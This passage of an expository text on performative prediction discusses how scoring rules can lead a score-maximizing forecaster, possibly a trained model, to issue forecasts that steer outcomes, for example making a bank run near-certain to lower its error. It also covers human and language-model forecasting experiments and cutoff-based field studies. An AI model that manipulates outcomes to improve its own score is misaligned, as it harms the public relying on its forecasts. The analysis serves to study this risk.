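for a small positive w. R has Lipschitz constant 1 − w, and p* is its only consistent forecast. If w were zero, every forecast would be consistent and would earn G(p). Since G is strictly convex, some other forecast p′ would earn more than p*. A small enough w changes the outcome after p′ very little, so p′ still earns more, although it is no longer exactly right.

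A consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can be best only if R′(p) or g(p) is zero there, and for squared error g is zero only at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when R is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost surely not consistent.

When several forecasts are consistent, the forecaster's choice can be disastrous. On the bank-run curve with consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, a forecast of 1 minimizes expected squared error but makes the chance of a run 94.6%. Its expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the consistent forecast of 0.1, because a run is then almost certain.

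### Errors by slope

For squared error, the formula implies that the best report p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − R(p̂)| ≤ L/2,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of R. If L is below 1, the distance from p̂ to the consistent forecast is at most L/(2(1 − L)). Under the logarithmic rule, the error is at most about 0.22L, less than half as much.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line responses with slopes from 0 to 1 and every possible position of the consistent forecast to see how close actual errors come to these limits. The table gives the largest values for squared error in this setting. These values follow directly from the formula for expected error.

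| Slope | Largest error | Limit on the error | Largest distance from the consistent forecast | Limit on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | None below 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | None below 1 |

The limits are exact for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the forecaster reports 0 or 1 and cannot exaggerate further. The outcome also follows the forecast more closely, so the error shrinks again. An almost accurate forecast can therefore be far from the consistent one.

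The distance can be even larger if the response has a kink. The supplement by Oesterheld and colleagues gives an example in which R rises with slope 0.97 for forecasts up to 0.8 and stays at 0.8 above that. The only consistent forecast is 0.8, but a forecast of 0 makes the probability of the event 0.024. The expected squared error is then 0.024, against 0.16 for the consistent forecast, so the forecaster reports 0. They prove that for any strictly proper rule, the distance can get arbitrarily close to 1 as L approaches 1.

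In this example, the forecaster's incentive happens to save the bank. If a forecast of 0.8 were the one that averted a crisis, the same incentive would work against the public.

### Better scoring rules, and their limits

For a single probability, a designer who knows L can make the error as small as desired. The exponential rule has G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, so g/g′ is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K. If L is 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the error to at most 0.01.

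However, the stakes then vary enormously. With K = 50, overstating the chance of a run by a given amount lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Payments to a human forecaster would have to range from cents to large sums, and a trained model might neglect accuracy where accuracy added little to its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem. For a fixed L, the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

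The exponential rule also makes the forecaster prefer some consistent forecasts over others. G rises with p, so on the bank-run curve a forecaster under this rule with a large K prefers to report a failure probability of about 0.9 and let the bank fail. If the designer applies the rule to the probability that the bank survives, the forecaster prefers to report a failure probability of about 0.1. The designer therefore needs to know which outcome is better before choosing the rule.

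With three or more possible outcomes, no strictly proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses with a given L. For small L, the worst-case error under any such rule is at least proportional to L.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic rule, which corresponds to squared error. They generated 1,000 random linear responses, and 948 of the calculations finished within a two-minute limit. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, roughly the effect of moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half of these distances were below 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance between the best report and the consistent forecast was 0.152.

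Stronger responses were associated with larger errors, but the correlation was only 0.31. The position of the consistent forecast mattered more, as one would expect from the factor p − 1/2 for a single probability. The limits based on L alone also exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average. A designer who knew only the strength of the response could therefore say little about the error in a particular case.

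These results apply to a forecaster that maximizes its score with full knowledge of R, but not to retraining or stop-gradients, which treat the outcome as given.

### People who forecast prices

In learning-to-forecast experiments, participants predict a price that depends on their own predictions. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) describes one with 78 participants at the University of Amsterdam. The published article is *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009).

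The participants, mostly students, formed 13 markets of six people and predicted the next price in each of 50 periods. If m is the average of the six predictions, the price was

- (20/21)(123 − m) in the six markets with negative feedback, and
- (20/21)(m + 3) in the seven markets with positive feedback,

plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.5. Negative feedback resembles the wheat market, where a higher forecast lowers the price. Positive feedback resembles a stock market, where traders who expect a high price buy more and so raise it. Participants saw past prices and their own past predictions. They did not see the formulas or one another's predictions.

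Both responses are contractions with L = 20/21 (about 0.952) and a consistent forecast of 60. If everyone always predicted the previous price, the price's distance from 60 would halve about every 14 periods in either market, ignoring the shocks. The price would stay on one side of 60 with positive feedback and alternate between sides with negative feedback.

With human participants, the price under negative feedback settled close to 60 in all six groups, usually before the tenth period. That is much faster than if everyone had predicted the last price. Under positive feedback, the price swung slowly around 60 in most groups. The swings tended to shrink, but in two groups the price stayed mostly above 60, and it was unclear whether it would ever converge.

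The participants with positive feedback nevertheless agreed with one another sooner. Heemeijer and colleagues found that most members of each group predicted within 5% of the price by period 4 with positive feedback and by period 8 with negative feedback. Nearly everyone in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum, so participants who were far from the consistent forecast had little reason to think they were doing badly.

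### Why the direction of feedback matters

Banach's theorem covers the case in which a forecaster replaces each forecast with the latest outcome. Participants in the experiments could use any rule, and which rules earned them money depended on the direction of feedback, meaning whether higher forecasts raised or lowered the outcome. The Lipschitz constant does not depend on this direction, so it is the same in both markets even though their incentives are almost opposite.

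| | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the response | −0.952 | 0.952 |
| Price if all six predict 80 | 41.0 | 79.0 |
| Error of that prediction | 39.0 | 1.0 |
| Best prediction for one person if the other five predict 80 | 46.3 | 78.9 |

When everyone's forecast is 20 above the consistent forecast, their error is 39 under negative feedback but only 1 under positive feedback. The experiment paid 1,300 points for a perfect prediction, with a quadratic penalty that reduced the payment to zero for errors of 7 or more, so an error of 1 still earned 98% of the maximum. *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (Hommes, 2013) emphasizes the importance of such nearly correct shared beliefs in systems with positive feedback.

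A participant who knew that 60 was the consistent forecast would not have profited from knowing it. If five participants predict 80 and one predicts 60, the price with positive feedback is about 75.9, so the one who predicted 60 earns nothing and the others each earn about 65% of the maximum. With negative feedback, the best reply to five predictions of 80 is below 60, so individual incentives pull the average back towards the consistent forecast.

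Extrapolating trends also works much better with positive feedback. Suppose all six participants add the last price change to the last price. If the price has just risen from 50 to 52, they predict 54, and without shocks the next prices are 54.3, 56.7, 59.2 and 61.6. Every prediction is within 0.3 of the price, but the price passes 60 and then swings around it. Each cycle lasts about 29 periods, and the swings shrink by only 2.4% per period. This resembles the slow waves in the experiment.

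With negative feedback, the same rule makes the price swing more and more widely. After prices of 50 and 52, the next three are 65.7, 41.5 and 100.7. If participants instead add b times the last change to the last price, the price converges under negative feedback only when b is below 0.025, compared with any b from 0 up to 1.05 under positive feedback.

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) report in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* that the average estimate of b among the Amsterdam participants was 0.67 with positive feedback and zero with negative feedback. These estimates fit the incentives but do not fully explain the long swings, because deviations would shrink by about a fifth each period if everyone used b = 0.67 and started from the last price. Individual mistakes also contributed. Heemeijer and colleagues found that an occasional wild prediction could enlarge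 the swings with positive feedback but never destabilized the market with negative feedback.

The swings arise because six people are guessing what the others will predict. The scoring-rule problem does not explain the failure to converge, since the random shock has the same size whatever people predict, and participants therefore could not make the price easier to predict by moving it. A lone forecaster facing either formula would find it most profitable to predict the consistent value, 60.

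In *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz tested whether mispricing depends on the participants' task. In an asset market with positive feedback, some participants only predicted the price, some only chose how much to buy or sell, and some did both. In all three versions, the price departed from the fundamental value, which corresponds to the consistent forecast. The departures were larger when participants traded, and in some recurring bubbles the price reached three times the fundamental value.

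### Language models as participants

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the Amsterdam experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024. Each market had six copies of one model, which received the full price history and nearly the same instructions as the human participants. The researchers varied how many of its own earlier answers each copy received and how random its answers were.

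| | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | Near 60 within about 10 periods | Large swings, which settled in some groups |
| GPT-4 | Near 60 in 10–15 periods | Settled quickly, slightly above 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | Near 60 in about 25 periods | Large, slower swings without convergence |

The results in the table are for copies that were given their last three answers. When GPT-4 was given only its last answer, it did not converge in either kind of market. The response was the same contraction throughout, so no one could have predicted this difference from its Lipschitz constant.

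Like people, both models followed trends under positive feedback but not under negative feedback. GPT-4's average trend coefficient was close to the human one, and GPT-3.5's was higher. Copies of each model differed less from one another than people did.

GPT-3.5 also explained each prediction in words, and these explanations suggest how one of its bubbles ended. In period 39, one copy wrote that it expected the price to rise further but lowered its prediction by 2.5. This halted the rise, and over the next few periods the other copies began to predict a fall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the copy's explanation and its prediction to the randomness they had set in the model's answers. The turning point therefore seems to have come from noise and not from any recognition that the price was too high.

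More recent models vary in their behavior. In the simulated asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), some models created bubbles with prices up to 14.9 times the fundamental value, but the price stayed close to that value when all the traders were copies of the same frontier model.

These models found the consistent price when trading among their own copies, but they did not stabilize a mixed market. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash switched to following trends when other traders did. Markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and one copy of another model produced a bubble in every run. The switch makes sense for a trader who wants to be accurate, just as one person would have been wrong to predict 60 when the other five predicted 80. Testing a model among its own copies can therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave among other traders.

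### Public and private information

The price experiments have one consistent forecast, but *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) studied a situation that can have several equilibria. Participants chose between a safe payment and joining a speculative attack, which paid only if enough others joined. The number needed depended on the state of a simulated economy. In some sessions everyone saw this state exactly, and in others each person saw only a private estimate of it.

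Precise public information can allow several equilibria in a global game, and behaviour could become erratic if people switched between them. The experiment gave little sign of this. Most participants in both kinds of session followed a cutoff, attacking on one side of it and staying out on the other. Public information made them somewhat more willing to attack, but it did not make the results noticeably harder to predict.

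## Field measurements of responses to forecasts

Outside the laboratory, the response function R is unknown and hard to measure because each case gets only one forecast. If a school receives a forecast that a student has a 0.7 chance of graduating, researchers cannot observe what would have happened after a forecast of 0.8.

A graph of outcomes against forecasts does not show R either. Students with higher predicted chances graduate more often, but mainly because they were already doing better at school. Even if every school ignored the predictions, making R flat for each student, the graph would still rise.

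### Regression discontinuity

Studies that use cutoffs can avoid this problem. Suppose a school tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 0.755. Students with predictions of 0.754 and 0.756 are nearly alike, but only those at 0.754 get a tutor. If the two groups' graduation rates differ, tutoring is the likely reason.

Regression discontinuity applies this idea to a narrow band around the cutoff. Researchers fit one straight line to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measure the gap where the lines reach the cutoff:

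τ = (outcome just below) − (outcome just above).

A wider band contains more cases, which reduces random error, but straight lines fit the data less well. The method assumes that everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly at the cutoff. It can fail if people can place themselves on the side they prefer.

For cases near the cutoff, τ measures the jump in R. If τ is positive, the outcome drops as the forecast rises past the cutoff. The direction of the jump is the same for forecasts of graduating and of dropping out, because switching between them reverses both axes of the graph.

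### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year the system gave schools a predicted probability that each middle-school student would graduate on time. It labelled students high risk if that probability was below about 0.755, low risk if it was above about 0.815, and moderate risk in between.

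The department advised schools to prioritize high-risk students. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, reason that a high-risk label should therefore be a "self-negating" prophecy that raises the student's chance of graduating. To test this, they compared students within 0.01 of each cutoff, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

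| Change of label | Effect on graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are downward jumps, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. For the high-risk label, the 75% confidence interval for the size of the drop is 0.8 to 8.8 points. This is weak evidence, because a 75% interval would exclude zero a quarter of the time even if the label had no effect. With about twice as many students and the same estimate, the 95% interval would also just exclude zero.

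An effect of 4.8 points would matter to schools because it is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

Farina and Perdomo nevertheless cite this study as empirical evidence of a discontinuous jump. They write that graduation is much less likely above the cutoff than below it, which is stronger than the original result. Their claim can only apply to students close to the cutoff, since 97% of all low-risk students graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk students. In their companion paper, they call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice", partly on the basis of the Wisconsin study. The Wisconsin data are compatible with both a jump and no response at all.

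Schools had little guidance on what to do with a score, which may explain a small effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. A high-risk label may have led to tutoring in one school and no action in another.

Perdomo and colleagues also looked for effects away from the cutoffs. If the scores influence graduation, adding them to a model that already contains the students' other features might improve its predictions. This test also could not rule out that the scores had no effect.

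### Newborns just under 1,500 grams

Medicine provides stronger evidence of a downward jump, although the cutoff applies to a measurement rather than a forecast. American guidelines recommend intensive care for all babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams at birth. In *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, Almond, Doyle and colleagues used records of US births between 1983 and 2002. Babies just below the cutoff were about one percentage point less likely to die within a year than babies just above it, even though the risk of death generally falls as weight increases.

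*The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children* (Chyn, Gold and Hastings, 2019) follows 2,726 children in Rhode Island who weighed between 1,300 and 1,700 grams at birth. Children just below the 1,500-gram cutoff for very low birth weight later scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on school tests than those just above it, and were 17.1 percentage points more likely to enrol in college by age 22. In separate hospital records, babies just below the cutoff spent 3.4 more days in intensive care.

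Hospitals often round birth weights, so babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams could be unusual. Chyn and colleagues therefore left out babies within three grams of the cutoff. They checked every multiple of 100 grams from 1,600 to 3,000 and found no consistent pattern of jumps. The estimates stayed similar when they changed the width of the band or replaced the straight lines with curves, though some lost statistical significance.

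Suppose a hospital instead published each baby's predicted risk and gave extra care to those above a cutoff. These results suggest that actual risk would drop as the forecast rose past the cutoff. But they measure only the effect of the extra care. The effect of the forecast would also depend on whether doctors acted on it, and users of the Wisconsin system may not have acted on its forecasts.

### Search results

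When people follow a forecast, the jump goes in the opposite direction. A search engine's ranking is like a forecast of which results users will choose, and users tend to choose the results they see first.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how a search result's position affects its clicks, using a randomised experiment, which needs no cutoff. The study recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before they appeared. Over five months, it recorded 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. When a result's predicted relevance rises just above that of the result ranked before it, the two swap places and its clicks jump.

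In every order the researchers tried, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable, so a search engine that learned only from clicks would tend to keep whichever one it started with. The result that Google ranked first drew more clicks in first place than other results did there, so relevance still had some influence.

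The participants were a convenience sample, so the exact percentages may differ for other users. However, the European Commission reported a similar loss of clicks in the United Kingdom for a two-place drop.

### Elections

*Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (Granzier, Pons and Tricaud, 2019) studied 22,557 races in French local and parliamentary elections from 1958 to 2017. These elections have two rounds, a week apart. The top two candidates qualify for the second round, and a third or fourth can also qualify with enough votes. The study compared candidates who had almost the same number of first-round votes but different ranks. The table gives the higher-ranked candidate's advantage in percentage points.

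| First-round ranks | Chance of winning | Chance of staying in the race | Vote share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 5.8 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Second and third | 9.9 | 23.5 | 4.0 |
| Third and fourth | 2.2 | 14.6 | 2.5 |

All these jumps are upward. They partly reflect agreements between allied parties that the lower-ranked candidate will withdraw. Voters also unite behind the higher-ranked candidate to defeat a third candidate. But first place helped even when only two candidates had qualified, and Granzier and colleagues attribute this partly to a bandwagon effect. They found no difference in the amount or tone of newspaper coverage that could explain the advantage. Elections in 19 other countries showed similar jumps in the chance of winning.

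The voters in this study reacted to an official result, but Granzier and colleagues expect rankings in opinion polls to matter too. Suppose a poll has the same effect in a two-candidate race: the leader in the poll gains 0.65 points and the other candidate loses 0.65. If a candidate would get 50.3% without a poll, she gets 50.95% when the poll puts her ahead and 49.65% when it puts her behind. Forecasts of 50.95% and 49.65% are therefore both consistent, although they predict different winners. If she would get 51% without a poll, she wins either way, and only the forecast of 51.65% is consistent. An upward jump of this size therefore creates a second consistent forecast only in very close races.

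Lammers and colleagues describe two natural experiments in which early results and published polls seem to have had opposite effects on voters. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical problems made some people vote after the first results were out, and these voters appear to have shifted towards the leading candidates. In India, states banned the publication of polls at different times, and trailing parties did better where polls were available. A pollster therefore cannot assume that voters will respond in the same way in every country.

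### Matching jumps to theorems

The table shows what each direction implies for a forecast of a single number.

| Setting | Measured effect | Jump | Existence of a consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout scores in Wisconsin | 4.8 points, possibly zero | Down | Not guaranteed if the jump is real |
| Care for babies under 1,500 grams | About 1 point of mortality | Down | Not guaranteed |
| Google search results | 19 points of clicks | Up | Guaranteed if there are no downward jumps elsewhere |
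| First place in French elections | 5.8 points in the chance of winning | Up | Guaranteed if there are no downward jumps elsewhere |

The guarantee of a fixed point in the last two rows comes from Tarski's theorem on responses without downward jumps. It does not extend to forecasts for a whole page of search results, because moving one result up reduces the clicks on another. If a response jumps downward, the theorem does not guarantee a fixed point, though random mixtures of forecasts can still be stable.

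Even if a downward jump crosses the diagonal and leaves no consistent forecast, some forecast next to the cutoff is wrong by at most about half the size of the jump, as with forecasts on a grid. For a jump of 4.8 points, that is about 2.4 points.

The Wisconsin estimates can illustrate this. Students labelled moderate risk had scores between about 0.755 and 0.815, but 83% of them graduated. If the department corrected one such student's score to 0.83, the student would be relabelled low risk and might lose some help. If that lowered the chance of graduating by 2.2 percentage points, the chance would be 0.808, below the new score. Changing the score to 0.808 would restore the moderate-risk label and raise the chance to 0.83 again. No score is exactly right, but one just above 0.815 is wrong by less than one percentage point.

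### What one cutoff can reveal

A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a clearly measured jump shows that R is not a contraction. The absence of a jump does not show that R is a contraction, because R may be continuous at the cutoff and have a slope of 2 elsewhere. The slopes of the fitted lines do not measure the slope of R, because they mix the effect of the forecast with differences between the people who received different forecasts.

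A cutoff study also cannot distinguish a jump from a very steep slope. If the graduation rate fell by 4.8 points while the score rose by 0.001, the slope would be −48. R would still not be a contraction, but it would be continuous, so a consistent forecast would exist.

A school system could estimate the slope across the whole range by adding small random amounts to the scores it publishes and comparing the outcomes. It would need many students, because small changes in a score probably have small effects. Deliberately misreporting a student's risk also raises an ethical problem.

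### From individuals to totals

Even if each person's outcome jumps, the total may respond smoothly because people's scores are spread out. Different cutoffs among depositors smooth the total in the same way. About 6% of Wisconsin students had scores in the moderate-risk band, which is about 0.06 wide, so raising every score by 0.01 would move roughly 1% of students from high to moderate risk. If that lowered each of those students' chances of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, the statewide graduation rate would fall by about 0.05 points. The slope of the total response is therefore only about −0.05.

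This also qualifies Farina and Perdomo's claim that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever decision-makers use cutoffs. If few people have scores near the cutoff and their scores change smoothly with the model, a small change in the model moves few people across it, so the data change only slightly. The claim holds when many people share a score. Perdomo and colleagues propose a simpler system that uses only features of schools and districts. That system would give every student in a district the same score, so a tiny change in the model could move the whole district across the cutoff.

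A prediction about one person may also affect another person's outcome. If a counsellor has time for only ten students, a high-risk label for one may take help away from another. The two students' graduation chances then differ at the cutoff even if the total number of graduates stays the same. Similarly, when a French candidate's chance of winning rises, a rival's falls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore require that individuals do not interfere with one another before inferring a platform's influence over the whole population from the effect of a result's position.

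Opposite reactions to a poll can also cancel out. Lammers and colleagues followed 1,007 Polish voters through the 2019 parliamentary election. Voters who knew less about politics were more likely to switch to leading parties, while those who cared more about equality were more likely to switch to trailing ones. If equal numbers switch in each direction, a poll changes many votes but not the result, and the totals show no reaction.
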